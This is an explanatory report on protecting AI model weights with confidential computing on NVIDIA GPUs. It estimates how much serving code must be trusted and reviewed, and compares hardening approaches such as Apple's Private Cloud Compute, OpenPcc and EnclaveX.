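# How much code must be trusted when GPUs serve a protected AI model, and whether anyone can review it

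## What is trusted when a model runs inside protected hardware

A large language model is essentially a very large file of numbers, called weights. The largest models have hundreds of billions to a few trillion of them. Anyone who copies the file and rents enough computing power can run the model without restrictions or monitoring. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the research organisation RAND, is about how to keep these files from being stolen. Encryption protects the file in storage and on the network, but not while the model is answering questions, because the computation uses the unencrypted numbers. On an ordinary server, an administrator, or an intruder with an administrator's powers, can read those numbers from memory.

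Confidential computing closes that gap with hardware. A processor that supports it can set up a trusted execution environment (TEE), a hardware-isolated area whose memory the host's operating system and administrators cannot read. Running a model inside a TEE is called confidential inference. In mid-2024 RAND judged the technology not ready for production, but by June 2026, according to *OTRO* (2026), Meta, Microsoft and Google were building production systems with it. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), by the AI developer Anthropic and the security company Pattern Labs (since renamed Irregular), presents a reference design that assumes an attacker controls everything outside the TEE. Following one request through this design shows where the weights are unencrypted and which software is running alongside them at that point.

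### From encrypted file to answer

The model's owner encrypts the weights once, after training, and keeps the encrypted copy in ordinary cloud storage. The decryption key stays in a key management service, a program that holds keys and controls who can use them. A thief who steals the encrypted file can't read the weights without the key, but can keep the file in case the key leaks or someone breaks the cipher.

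Next, the server starts, and its regular software, the host, launches a confidential virtual machine (CVM), a TEE that holds a whole virtual machine, including its guest operating system. A CVM can use terabytes of memory, which gives large models the room they need. Older TEEs such as Intel's SGX protect a single process and slow down badly when the data no longer fits in their protected memory. The processor gives each CVM its own temporary key and uses it to encrypt whatever the CVM writes to memory.

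As the CVM boots, the hardware computes hashes of the boot code, the operating system and the applications. These hashes, called measurements, are short fingerprints that change if anyone alters the software. The hardware then signs the measurements to produce an attestation, a statement of which code a TEE has loaded.

The GPU needs its own check. GPU confidential computing, which NVIDIA introduced commercially with its Hopper chips, isolates GPU memory and encrypts traffic between the GPU and a CVM. NVIDIA has published few details, so Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026) pieced them together in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* by intercepting traffic on an H100. The factory burns a unique identity key into each chip. When the GPU starts, it derives a signing key from its built-in secret and measurements of its firmware, and it signs a report of 64 records, each with the hash of a measured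 component. A verifier inside the CVM traces the certificates back to NVIDIA, checks with an NVIDIA service whether any have been revoked, and compares the hashes with NVIDIA's reference values. If everything matches, the user can switch the GPU to its ready state.

Now the CVM can ask for the key to the weights:

1. The CVM creates a temporary key pair and puts the public half into its attestation document.
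2. It sends the document to the key service over a connection that the untrusted host relays.
3. The key service checks the hardware's signature and compares the measurements with those on its approved list.
4. If they match, the key service encrypts the weights' key with the CVM's temporary public key and sends it back. Only that CVM can open it.

The CVM decrypts the weights into its private memory. The GPU cannot read that memory directly, and the connection between the two is open to tampering. Software in the CVM therefore encrypts the weights again, with keys it has negotiated with the GPU, and places them in a staging buffer that the host can see. The GPU fetches the weights, checks them and decrypts them into a protected region of its own memory. On machines with several GPUs, the links between the GPUs also carry encrypted traffic, according to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing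 Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026). The weights stay unencrypted in GPU memory, where access rules in the hardware protect them. According to *CloakLM* (2026), this memory is not encrypted because the GPU reads the weights on every pass through the model, and encryption would slow each read too much.

The system can take a request only at this point. The user's prompt arrives encrypted. In the stricter version of the design, it stays encrypted until it is inside the CVM, but in the looser version the cloud provider decrypts it first. The serving framework, software such as vLLM, groups the prompt with others and launches a series of kernels, which are small programs that run on the GPU. The kernels combine the prompt with the weights and produce the answer piece by piece. The answer goes back through the CVM and out through the host.

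That last step is hard to secure. A model must send output to be useful, so the output channel has to stay open, and code that can both read the weights and write to that channel can send the weights out.

### Trusted to guarantee what

The glossary of NIST, the US standards agency, defines a *trusted computing base (TCB)* as all the protection mechanisms in a system, including hardware and firmware, that together enforce a security policy. In more practical terms, the TCB is all the hardware, firmware and software whose failure or malicious behavior could break a stated security guarantee. Calling a component "trusted" means only that the guarantee fails if the component does.

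A system therefore has a separate TCB for each guarantee it makes. For example, the host's operating system is outside the TCB for keeping the weights secret, because the memory encryption and the attestation check should hold even when the host is hostile. But it is inside the TCB for keeping the service up, because whoever controls the host can switch the machine off. Gu, Valdez and colleagues state explicitly that NVIDIA's system offers no protection against denial of service.

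The guarantee that matters here is that no person or outside program obtains the weights. Its TCB includes the processor, the GPU and the enclave code, meaning all software that runs inside the TEE and can therefore reach decrypted weights. In a CVM, the enclave code is large because it includes the guest operating system, the GPU driver (through which the operating system and applications control the GPU), the serving framework and the libraries it uses. The CVM holds the weights before the GPU does and has full privileges to configure the GPU, so Gu and colleagues conclude that compromising the CVM also undermines the GPU's protection. The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group drafting a security standard for AI developers, lists the same dependence as a gap in current hardware, since memory isolation on NVIDIA's Blackwell chips relies on a TEE on the CPU (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues,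 *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, 2026).

The TCB also includes the key service, which is easy to overlook. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe an attacker who takes over the owner's administrator account at the cloud provider, edits one access rule and decrypts the weights without attacking a TEE. Compilers, build systems and chip firmware are part of the TCB too, because any of them can change what the approved code does.

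### What attestation leaves open

Attestation protects against an attacker swapping the approved software for a doctored copy. The copy's measurements would differ from the approved ones, so the key service would not release the key. But comparing measurements does not show whether the approved software itself has flaws.

Suppose an engineer adds a debugging command to the enclave code that returns any weight by its position in the file, and the command survives into the release. The build is clean, and the measurement is correct and on the approved list, so the key service releases the key, as it should. Someone then calls the command a few hundred billion times and copies out all the weights, even though every check passed.

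*NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (Gu, Stephen and colleagues, 2025) notes that secure boot shows that firmware is authentic and signed but cannot show that it is free of vulnerabilities. Old enclave releases also create a risk that Pattern Labs and Anthropic call "Bring Your Own Vulnerable Enclave". If the owner retires an enclave because of a flaw but forgets to remove its measurement from the key service's list, an attacker can start the old version, obtain the key through the normal process and then exploit the flaw.

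With attestation, the owner has to trust the code instead of whoever runs the server, and somebody has to decide whether the code deserves that trust.

### What "audited" would have to mean

RAND's report sets out five levels of protection for model weights. The highest, Security Level 5 (SL5), is meant to defend against the most capable states. According to Pattern Labs and Anthropic, the top two levels require that the code inside the TEE be "prespecified, audited, and signed", and that the audit ensure the TEE does not leak the weights and uses them directly only where the AI workload needs them.

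A machine can check two of those three properties, by comparing the code's hashes with a list fixed in advance and by verifying the signature. Whether code has been "audited" is a judgement, and the word could cover anything from a few hours with a scanning tool to years of work.

RAND's other requirements suggest a strict reading. At Security Level 4, the second highest, an organisation should shrink its attack surface until people can comprehensively harden and review what remains, often by hand. RAND also warns, in its rules for staff who work with weights, that code can expose the weights even if it contains no instruction to copy them. The debugging command above is close to RAND's own example, a function that reads one weight at a time. A subtler case is code that lets a user run the model with any loss function (a formula that scores the model's output) and see the score. This looks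 like a normal research tool, but an engineer can easily use it to extract the weights. Thiergart and colleagues add that an attacker may be able to get data out by combining approved operations that are each harmless alone. Auditors therefore cannot rule out a leak by checking each function separately.

People review source code, but the hardware measures the compiled program, so reviewers also need a way to check that the two match. The cleanest remedy in the reference design is a reproducible build, where several parties independently compile the same source and check that they get identical results. This only works if the parties have the source code, and NVIDIA keeps most of the relevant GPU firmware closed, along with the part of its driver software that applications use directly. Each update also produces a new measurement and needs its own audit.

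Taken literally, "audited" means that someone competent has examined all the enclave code, in the exact version in use, for every route by which information about the weights could reach the exit. That is reasonable to ask of a small program but strange to ask of a stack that includes the machine-learning library PyTorch. *Here is a GIFT* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) puts PyTorch alone at 2.4 million lines.

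### Who is trusted, and what they have to catch

Confidential inference is attractive because it removes the need to trust most people, including the cloud provider's administrators and most of the owner's own staff. The owner must still trust a small group of engineers who write the enclave code, reviewers who read it and people who approve a release by putting its measurement on the key service's list. These people may never have permission to see the weights, but they can leak all of them by approving code that does so. Anyone who can edit the key service's rules has the same power.

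RAND's controls address part of this problem. From Security Level 3 upwards, at least two people must approve each change to sensitive code, with no way to bypass this, and the number of people able to copy the weights is capped at 20. The experts RAND interviewed disagreed sharply about such caps. Some wanted the total number of people with access kept in the low tens, while others thought that unnecessary or unworkable. But if the enclave contains a large open-source library, a cap on access doesn't cover the volunteers who contribute to it, even though their code runs beside the weights.

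Reviewers have to look for both vulnerabilities, which are accidental flaws that an attacker can use, and backdoors, which are flaws that somebody put in on purpose.

Vulnerabilities matter more than usual here because the host is assumed to be hostile and relays everything the CVM receives. A mistake in how code inside the CVM parses a prompt or a network reply can let an attacker run commands there. On an ordinary server, Shi and colleagues used a known flaw in vLLM to replace the function that looks up each user's stored data with one that always returned the first user's data. A test user called Bob then got a reply greeting him as Alice. That attack exposed user data, but an attacker running code in the same place inside a CVM could try to steal the weights. The boot measurements would still match the expected values, because the CVM did load the approved version of vLLM.

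A backdoor can have the same effects as an accidental vulnerability and may look like one. Ordinary testing has a fair chance of finding an accidental flaw because nobody has tried to hide it. Someone who plants a backdoor expects the code to be reviewed, and can put the flaw where reviewers are least likely to read and make it respond only to an input that no tester would try. Fixing a hundred vulnerabilities is therefore little evidence about whether a backdoor is present. If a state wants the model's weights badly enough, review has to address both accidental flaws and backdoors.

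If no one can review all the code that GPU serving needs, a developer has several options. One is to keep the whole stack and harden it, so that it has fewer flaws and they are harder to exploit. Another is to write a purpose-built runtime, which is software that serves one kind of model on one kind of hardware, omits general features, and is short enough to read. The developer can also move most of the serving software outside the trusted boundary, where it handles only encrypted data, and leave the rest of the work to a small trusted component. Or the developer can rely less on reading the code and more on formal verification (machine-checked proof that code meets a written specification), together with hard limits on how much data can leave the trusted boundary.

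## How large the GPU serving stack is

Even with a stripped-down operating system, serving a model on NVIDIA GPUs takes about 6 million lines of code that outsiders can read, plus an unknown amount that only NVIDIA can read. The 6 million is the sum of three figures from Shi and colleagues: 3.6 million lines for vLLM and its dependencies, 1.4 million for the GPU driver and 1 million for a minimal Linux kernel. The total is rough, since much of this code never runs on a server and a standard Linux kernel would add a lot more.

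### The layers, from the top down

A prompt first reaches a serving framework such as the open-source vLLM, which batches requests and keeps track of GPU memory. A model library such as Transformers supplies model definitions and the code that splits text into tokens, the word fragments that models work with. PyTorch stores the weights as large arrays and chooses a GPU kernel for each operation on them. The Python interpreter runs much of this code, along with many smaller packages for jobs such as handling web requests.

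These layers normally run in the same process that holds the weights. An operating system isolates processes from each other but not the code within one, so a package that only formats log messages can read the weights as easily as PyTorch can.

The next layers belong to CUDA, NVIDIA's platform for running general computations on its GPUs. CUDA libraries contain GPU kernels for common jobs such as multiplying matrices. The CUDA runtime and the user-mode driver turn PyTorch's calls into GPU commands and move the weights to the GPU. The kernel-mode driver runs inside the operating system with full privileges, starts the GPU and negotiates the encryption keys. Below that is the guest operating system, usually Linux, which manages the CVM's memory and can therefore read all of it. The last layer is the firmware on the GPU.

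The line counts below come from Shi and colleagues, except the full Linux figure, which is from Slashdot's *AI Makes Linux 7.4 Merge Window the Largest in Kernel History* (2026).

| Layer | Access to unencrypted weights | Source code | Lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serving framework (vLLM) | Yes, loads them | Open | 146,000 |
| Model library (Transformers) | Yes, same process | Open | 615,000 |
| PyTorch | Yes, stores them | Open | 2.4 million |
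| Python and other packages | Yes, same process | Mostly open | No separate count |
| CUDA libraries and runtime | Yes, move them and compute with them | Mostly closed | Unknown |
| User-mode GPU driver | Yes, prepares them for transfer | Closed | Unknown |
| Kernel-mode GPU driver | Holds the keys that protect the transfer | Open | About 1.4 million |
| Guest Linux kernel | Yes, controls the CVM's memory | Open | 1 million (minimal) to 31.4 million (everything) |
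| GPU firmware | Yes, manages the memory that holds them | Closed | Unknown |

The figure of 3.6 million lines for vLLM and its dependencies is probably too low. vLLM, Transformers and PyTorch account for almost 3.2 million, which leaves about 440,000 for everything else. Shi and colleagues also found that vLLM imports 244 dynamic libraries, which are compiled separately and loaded when the program runs. Some of those are presumably parts of PyTorch, and others may be closed-source, but 440,000 lines still seems low for the rest and the Python interpreter.

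Replacing the serving framework would not shrink the stack much, because vLLM's own code is only about 4% of the 3.6 million lines. Triton Server, NVIDIA's open-source alternative, has 78,000 lines, but it also needs a library such as PyTorch to run the model.

### The closed parts

NVIDIA publishes source code for its kernel-mode driver with every release and recommends this open version on all GPUs that support it. The company also ships a proprietary version based on the same source. But according to NVIDIA's notes for an earlier release, the open driver needs GPU firmware and user-mode driver components from the matching release, and both are closed-source.

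Shi and colleagues list 1.4 million lines for the "CUDA driver", which presumably describes the open kernel-mode code, since outsiders cannot count lines in the user-mode driver. Older papers give other driver sizes that still get repeated. Wu, Tian and Kim (2023), in *Building GPU TEEs using CPU Secure Enclaves with GEVisor*, put AMD's Linux driver at 1.79 million lines as of Linux 5.9, and nouveau, an independent open-source driver for NVIDIA cards, at 209,000. By June 2026 the AMD driver had grown to about 6.35 million lines, according to the blogger sk in *Linux Kernel 7.2 Hits 43 Million Lines*.

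The weights pass through the closed code. Gu and colleagues identified six types of data path between the CVM and the GPU, and the weights travel along the one that CUDA manages. It is the only path whose security the researchers could not assess.

They got a partial view of it by writing a small CUDA program and loading a modified copy of OpenSSL, a widely used open-source encryption library, in place of the normal one. This let them watch the user-mode driver fetch two sets of keys from the kernel-mode driver and call OpenSSL's encryption functions. They could not see what the CUDA software did between those calls, and they label their account of how it protects weights as speculation. If the driver does use OpenSSL to encrypt the weights before sending them, then OpenSSL receives them unencrypted and should be added to the inventory.

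Firmware is even harder to inspect, because it runs on small processors inside the GPU. One, the GPU System Processor, manages the GPU's resources. Another, SEC2, handles security tasks such as decrypting data and erasing memory. NVIDIA typically bundles firmware for the System Processor with its driver releases, so a routine driver update can also replace closed code on the GPU.

It is unclear which processor inside the chip performs attestation. A 2023 NVIDIA talk described a third processor doing so, while the company's patents describe SEC2 doing so. Gu and colleagues point out that the difference doesn't affect security, since both processors are inside the trusted boundary. An auditor would still want to know which processor's firmware to read.

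### What researchers found in NVIDIA's design

Gu and colleagues presented their reconstruction at the machine-learning systems conference MLSys in 2026. They built it by adding logging to the open drivers, running test programs on an H100 and comparing the results with NVIDIA's patents and talks. They reported their security findings to NVIDIA. None provides a way to steal weights, but several show that the host can see or access more than it should.

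A GPU's control registers are small storage locations through which software configures the device. In confidential mode, a firewall is supposed to hide most of them from the host. To test this, the researchers read the H100's entire 16-megabyte register space four bytes at a time, which took about 4.2 million reads. With confidential mode on, 99.78% of the reads returned zero, but 1,042 locations still returned other values. NVIDIA doesn't publicly document what each register does, so the researchers couldn't tell whether these are harmless, and they asked the company why these registers need to be accessible.

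Gu and colleagues found a clearer problem in how the driver controls the GPU. The kernel-mode driver leaves commands for the System Processor in memory that the host can also read and change. Encryption covers the contents of each command but not its header or the pointers that mark which command comes next. A hostile host could find the command queue by scanning memory for a page that begins with its own address. It could then change the pointers so that the GPU repeats, skips or reorders commands. They describe this as a possible partial loss of integrity and recommend encrypting the headers and pointers too.

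Transfer timing also leaks some information. The researchers recorded 4,394 transfers between the CPU and the System Processor over the life of one CVM. Transfers of 4,096 bytes took noticeably longer than those of 256 bytes or less, so an observer on the host could estimate how much data was moving.

There is another gap in how GPU memory is erased. The driver sends signed instructions to SEC2, which checks the signature before wiping the memory. But SEC2 can only decrypt, so its completion signals are unprotected and the host could tamper with them.

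Gu and colleagues attribute these gaps to NVIDIA's aim of letting existing applications run unchanged. To do that, NVIDIA added encryption to an older stack that moves data in many different ways, and each way needed its own fix. A line count doesn't measure this complexity. Anyone can read the code that writes the unencrypted headers, because it is in the open driver, but it took a research team and a test machine to work out what a hostile host could do with those headers.

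### From repository size to reachable code

The number of lines in a project depends on how they are counted. In June 2026, sk ran four counting tools on the same copy of Linux 7.2-rc1, a test version, and got totals from 40.4 million to 43.2 million. The lowest count left out about 2.1 million lines of files that describe hardware, because the tool did not recognise the format. The highest included every line of every file, even documentation and images.

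A bigger problem is that repositories contain code that a given server will never use. Drivers make up more than half of Linux, Leemhuis notes in *Linux breaks through the 40 million line mark*. The largest is the AMD graphics driver, which a server with NVIDIA GPUs doesn't need. Much of that driver consists of long lists of register definitions written by a program. According to Techzine, about a third of the changes in Linux 7.3-rc1 were AMD graphics code and register definitions. Reviewing a generated file line by line makes little sense when a reviewer can check the program that wrote it and run that program again.

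Linux is a good example of how far the numbers can fall:

1. **Repository:** The source tree had 41.6 million lines on November 1, 2026, just before the first test version of Linux 7.4, according to Slashdot.
2. **Code:** Taking out 5.2 million blank lines and 5.0 million lines of comments leaves 31.4 million.
3. **Shipped code:** Shi and colleagues put a minimal Linux kernel for a CVM at 1 million lines, or about 3% of the code in the repository. This percentage is an estimate, since their kernel is not Linux 7.4 and they may have counted differently.
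4. **Reachable code:** Suppose that a fifth of the minimal kernel can run while the server is handling requests. That would be 200,000 lines. The fifth is an assumption for illustration, not a measurement.

The first figure, 41.6 million, is about 200 times the last, 200,000. Someone could quote the first to make the problem look hopeless or the last to sell a product.

The relevant amount of code depends on what the reviewer is looking for. An accidental flaw is dangerous only if an attacker can get the program to run the faulty code, so a reviewer looking for such flaws needs, in principle, to count only reachable code. But the host is hostile, and it can send malformed data that triggers error-handling code that never runs in ordinary use. Recording which lines normally run would therefore miss some of the lines an attacker can reach.

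Drivers are a particular concern because the untrusted host presents the virtual hardware in a CVM. On an ordinary computer, sk says, many drivers stay inactive until someone connects the matching hardware. But if a CVM's guest kernel includes a driver for some obscure device, the host may be able to activate it by pretending the device is there. Leaving the driver out of the build is therefore safer than assuming it will stay inactive.

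The 1 million lines of shipped code are the better measure for backdoors, because whoever planted one knows how to trigger it. The same reasoning applies to PyTorch, which includes everything needed to train and run models. A server that only answers prompts never uses most of the training code, but that code must still be trusted as long as it is in the enclave.

A count of source lines understates how much code must be trusted, because it leaves out closed binaries. A reviewer can convert a binary back into low-level instructions, but these lack the comments and most of the names that make source code readable. A stack with 5 million open lines and one large closed library could easily be harder to review than a fully open stack of 6 million lines.

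### Known flaws, and what CVE counts measure

Several recent flaws in serving software let attackers run their own code on the server. A malicious model file could trigger the 2025 vLLM flaw that Shi and colleagues used in their Alice and Bob demonstration. Attackers could get around the first fix on servers with a PyTorch version older than 2.6.0. Someone who reviewed only vLLM's code could have approved that fix without noticing that it depended on the PyTorch version.

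Another vLLM flaw from 2025 allowed remote code execution through a communication service that passes data between parts of the serving system. Shi and colleagues list a similar flaw in Triton Server that attackers could use without logging in. In confidential inference, flaws in network-facing code are a greater worry than malicious model files, because the hostile host controls the network but the owner supplies the model.

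People usually compare the safety of software projects by counting their CVEs, which are publicly catalogued vulnerabilities. Shi and colleagues counted them for six projects. Besides those already mentioned, their survey includes TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning library, and ONNX, a format for moving models between libraries. The last column is calculated from their figures.

| Project | Lines | CVEs | CVEs per 100,000 lines |
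|---|---|---|---|
| TensorFlow | 1.9 million | 439 | 23 |
| vLLM | 146,000 | 31 | 21 |
| Triton Server | 78,000 | 7 | 9 |
| ONNX | 128,000 | 4 | 3 |
| PyTorch | 2.4 million | 18 | 0.8 |
| Transformers | 615,000 | 4 | 0.7 |

TensorFlow has 24 times as many CVEs as PyTorch, although its codebase is smaller. The two libraries do similar work, and a large part of the gap probably comes from how people search for flaws and report them, so the CVE counts don't show that PyTorch is 24 times safer.

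Reporting habits alone can make a large difference to a project's CVE count. Libraries like these contain many small operations, and malformed input can make some of them crash or leak data. One of the TensorFlow exploits in the survey, for example, leaks data through a single operation that splits text into short sequences. A project that files a CVE for every such operation will soon have hundreds, while one that fixes the same problems as ordinary bugs will have few.

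Flaws are also hard to assign to a single project. The survey lists three example exploits for PyTorch, but all three target TorchServe and PyTorch Lightning, which are separate projects built around PyTorch. A server could run PyTorch without either of them.

When people search code harder, they find more vulnerabilities, as happened with Linux. Through much of the Linux 6 series, developers fixed roughly 500 CVEs per release, according to Tom's Hardware's *Linux kernel nears record 2,000 vulnerabilities per release*. The number passed 1,500 with Linux 7.2 in 2026, mainly because people had started using AI tools to search the code, including obscure parts that humans rarely revisit. Many of the reports concerned minor problems in little-used drivers. Linux did not become three times as dangerous, and it may well have become safer, since attackers can no longer use a fixed vulnerability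 on an updated system.

A low count can therefore mean that the code is good or that few people have looked at it. vLLM's high rate is also ambiguous, because a popular new project tends to have more bugs and also attracts more researchers. CUDA is the hardest case to interpret. Shi and colleagues cite a vulnerability database that they say shows no public CVEs for CUDA in the past decade, and they take this as a sign that CUDA is relatively secure. But a search under one product name can miss flaws that the database lists under another, such as NVIDIA's graphics driver. The CUDA runtime is also closed source, so most of the people who find flaws in PyTorch or Linux by reading the source cannot do the same for CUDA.

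## Keeping the whole stack and hardening it

The least disruptive option is to keep the large stack. The developer puts the ordinary serving software inside a CVM, trusts all of it, and adds barriers so that a single flaw does less damage. Apple took this approach in 2026 when it started running private AI requests on Google's servers.

### The case for familiar software

The main attraction of this approach is that Linux, the GPU driver and vLLM run unchanged, because a CVM looks like an ordinary virtual machine to the software inside it. When vLLM's developers support a new model or fix a flaw, the owner can take the new version, check it and approve its measurement.

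Many people also look for flaws in familiar software. The AI-assisted searches that pushed Linux past 1,500 fixed CVEs per release help everyone who runs Linux, while a private replacement gets only the scrutiny its owner pays for. The replacement's programmers would also have to solve problems that older projects got wrong at first, such as handling malformed input safely. A short program full of new mistakes could be easier to break into than a long one that people have attacked for years. This argument works better for accidental flaws than for backdoors, because a project with many outside contributors gives an attacker more ways to plant a backdoor.

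Performance is another reason, since developers have spent years tuning these frameworks. How much speed they keep in confidential mode is less clear. *OpenPcc* (2026) presents an open-source prototype that ran Llama-3 8B, a small language model, with vLLM on one H100. Compared with an unprotected server, it took a median of 6.73% longer to produce the first token and generated later tokens a median of 3.78% more slowly. In *ENCLAVEX*, Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues (2026) ran a model of the same size on the newer H200 and measured a throughput overhead of 35% to 63%, with the lower figure for large batches.

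The choice of baseline probably explains much of the gap. OpenPcc's unprotected server already sent its traffic through a gateway that slowed it down. Schambach and colleagues used a heavily optimised engine with 8-bit weights, so the GPU finished its work sooner and the encrypted transfers took up a larger share of the time. A smaller stack on the same hardware would also need those encrypted transfers, so the overhead is a weak argument against the familiar stack.

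### Apple's move to Google Cloud

Apple launched Private Cloud Compute (PCC) in 2024 to handle AI requests too demanding for a phone. At first it ran only on Apple's chips in Apple's data centres. In June 2026, Apple announced in *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* that PCC would also run on Google Cloud, using NVIDIA GPUs, Intel processors that support CVMs, and Google's Titan security chip.

Apple had built its newest models with Google. Jonathan Sandhu, a systems architect quoted in InfoQ's *Apple Extends Private Cloud Compute to Google Cloud for the First Time* (2026), said the design solved "a business dependency problem" in which Apple needed Google's computing capacity and had to make it private enough to use. If Sandhu is right, Apple's decision is only weak evidence that a general GPU stack is as safe as Apple's own.

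Apple counts every component as part of its TCB, from the firmware through the host and guest operating systems to the application code. The host is normally outside the TCB for secrecy, but Apple includes it because CVMs do not reliably stop side-channel attacks, in which someone who controls the host infers secrets from traces such as timing. A guarantee that covers those attacks therefore depends on the host too.

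Apple therefore applies the same rules to the host as to the guest. The hardware attests the software on both, and nobody gets privileged access while the system is running. Apple and Google also wrote an open-source host stack so that outsiders can inspect it, according to *Powering the next era of Confidential AI* (Patil and Lagar-Cavilla, 2026).

Inside the guest, Apple divides the work so that an attacker who breaks into one part does not automatically control the rest. A dedicated process does the first parsing of network data for each request. It runs in its own namespace, an operating-system feature that limits which files, processes and connections a program can see. An attacker who takes over the parser with a malformed request still needs another flaw to reach the model, in the kernel or in the software that receives the parser's output.

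The inference software is harder to isolate because many users share it. Apple restarts it after a short time, which removes an intruder who has gained control of the running program and limits how many requests they can read. The restart doesn't fix the flaw that let the intruder in, so the same attack may work again.

A separate CVM, isolated from external input, holds the attested keys. An attacker who takes over the inference software may be able to read the requests it is processing but should not be able to copy those keys and use them elsewhere.

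Other measures guard against fake or tampered hardware. A root of trust is the component, usually a chip, on which a chain of security checks rests. If Apple relied only on Intel's root of trust, someone who stole an Intel signing key could make a fake server look genuine. Apple therefore requires attestation from at least two independent vendors for any component that could leak user data. It also records all the Google hardware in the PCC fleet in a ledger whose old entries it can't secretly change, which makes it harder to slip a tampered machine into the fleet.

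Apple has also promised to publish all the binaries, provide research tools and give outside researchers access to live servers in a special research mode. User devices accept only software that Apple has approved cryptographically. Publishing the binaries makes it harder for Apple to secretly approve a version that spies on users.

At the Confidential Computing Summit later in June, Apple's security chief, Ivan Krstić, described four levels of protection for cloud AI. According to Converge Digest's *Apple Extends Private Cloud Compute Beyond Apple Data Centers* (2026), Level 0 relies mainly on company policy and Level 1 adds measured boot and tamper-resistant logs. Level 2 adds public verification and stops operators from singling out a user, and Level 3 adds defences against side channels and tampered hardware. Krstić argued that most systems now in use reach Level 1 at best, according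 to the Confidential Computing Consortium's *Confidential Computing Summit 2026* (2026).

Apple also promised an updated PCC Security Guide for later in 2026, but does not appear to have published it by early December. In its June announcement, Apple did not give a line count, name the serving framework or say how often the inference software restarts. It did say that the Google servers would reach the full set of protections only gradually over the summer.

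### OpenPcc and EnclaveX

The two research prototypes run on hardware that anyone can buy. Neither comes with a measurement of its TCB, but both keep nearly all of the ordinary stack inside the CVM.

In OpenPcc, the CVM contains Debian Linux, the NVIDIA driver, CUDA and vLLM, so it probably has more than the 6 million readable lines of a stack with a minimal kernel. OpenPcc hardens the system mainly by removing ways to access it. The system has no shell, remote login, privileged account or package manager, and it accepts only inference and attestation requests. It also restarts its worker processes periodically. The gateway that routes requests is outside the trusted boundary because it handles only encrypted prompts.

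EnclaveX addresses the case where an administrator can still get inside a CVM. Many companies manage their servers with Kubernetes, and Schambach and colleagues point out that a Kubernetes administrator can open a command session in a CVM and act as its most powerful user. Hardware encryption doesn't prevent this because the session runs inside the protected area.

EnclaveX therefore repeats the attestation and key-release steps for one application instead of the whole CVM. The hardware attests the guest operating system and a kernel module, which measures the AI application and signs the result. The key service, which runs in its own TEE, then sends the decryption keys only to that application.

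The guest kernel's memory-dumping features are also disabled, so the administrator cannot simply copy the application's memory. Schambach and colleagues found no measurable slowdown compared with an ordinary CVM, and the extra attestation step lengthened attestation by only about 1%.

EnclaveX removes a person from the trusted group but little code from the trusted computing base (TCB), although Schambach and colleagues describe it as minimising the TCB. The guest kernel can still read the weights, the serving software and GPU driver remain in the TCB, and EnclaveX adds its own runtime and kernel module to the code that needs review.

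### What outsiders can check

A company can publish its binaries without publishing all of their source code. When Apple opened PCC to researchers in 2024, it released the binaries, a virtual PCC server that can run on a Mac, and the source for "certain key components", according to Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute*. *OpenPcc* notes that outsiders can confirm which binary a PCC server runs but cannot rebuild it from source to check that the two match. *Apple WWDC Announces Privacy Leap Off a Cliff*, a post on the security blog flyingpenguin, makes the same objection to the Google version.

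NVIDIA's closed code makes this harder. Publishing the user-mode driver lets more people examine it, but only as machine instructions. The AI company Cohere also puts the inference server in a CVM for its confidential inference service, and it publishes reproducible, open-source images for that service. But Cohere's *Security Model* acknowledges that some of its suppliers' firmware and virtual-device code is closed and that outsiders can't audit it.

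Having more people read the code does uncover flaws. *Beyond Prompt Injection* (Sentry, July 2026) describes one that Sentry's founder, Drinor Selmanaj, found in the Apple-silicon version of PCC using Apple's virtual server. The code that sets up a server as it boots did not check file names in the archives it unpacked, so an attacker who controlled the configuration could write files with full privileges. Selmanaj used this to redirect the server's telemetry, including telemetry about AI requests, to an outside machine. Apple paid $150,000 for the report.

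This case partly supports the argument for familiar software, because the mistake was in Apple's own setup code, which called an established archive library without turning on its safety options. The published source also contained an empty function that should have validated the configuration. Publishing the source allowed Selmanaj to find the problem, but it did not ensure that anyone would find it before release.

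Public inspection therefore works best as a supplement to internal review. Outsiders choose what to examine, and they may start only after a release is in use. Apple's bounty programme, as announced in 2024, pays up to $1 million for a remote attack that gives full control. That is a good reason for an independent researcher to report one, but a state that wants to use the flaw would keep it secret.

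Attestation is also easy to get wrong when there is so much software to measure. According to flyingpenguin, the security firm Trail of Bits audited a similar WhatsApp system in 2025 and found eight serious flaws that let altered systems pass attestation because the measurements were incomplete. The research prototypes have similar gaps. OpenPcc's client accepts a processor whose security status is "out of date", and Schambach and colleagues' attestation test skipped GPU measurements that the verifier did not recognise. A production system could close these gaps, but its reviewers would have to check the verification rules as well as the code inside the CVM.

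### From user data to model weights

Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* explains that Apple designed PCC to keep a user's personal data from everyone else, including Apple's own staff. Stopping an employee from stealing model weights is a different problem, and only some of Apple's measures help with it.

| Measure | Use against an insider who wants the weights |
|---|---|
| Separate parsing process | Little, if the insider can change the code that loads the weights |
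| Short-lived inference software | Interrupts an intruder, but a backdoor in the approved code comes back after each restart |
| Keys in a separate CVM | Can protect the weights' decryption key, but not the decrypted weights |
| Two roots of trust and a hardware ledger | Strong against fake or altered servers |
| No privileged access | Strong against administrators who would otherwise log in and copy the weights |
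| Published binaries | Preserve evidence of a backdoor, but may not reveal it in time |

One of Apple's main protections does not carry over to model weights. PCC prevents attackers from steering a chosen user's requests to a server they control, so they would have to compromise the whole fleet to be sure of getting that user's data. But servers running the same model hold the same weights, so a thief needs only one complete copy, which can come from any of them.

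PCC also deletes user data after each request, while the weights have to stay in memory. Frequent restarts limit how much an intruder can copy before having to break in again, but that may still be a lot. A model with a trillion one-byte weights takes up a terabyte, which a 10-gigabit-per-second connection can transfer in about 13 minutes. If the software restarted every five minutes, an intruder could copy the whole model by breaking in three or four times.

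Who checks the attestation matters even more. In PCC, the user's device decides whether to trust a server, and a dishonest Apple employee does not control that device. When weights are being protected, the owner's key service decides, and the insider may work for the team that runs it. To get a similar benefit, the owner would need people outside that team to approve each release, and a key service that refuses any release missing from a public log. But the owner may not want to publish its serving binaries, since they could reveal commercial secrets.

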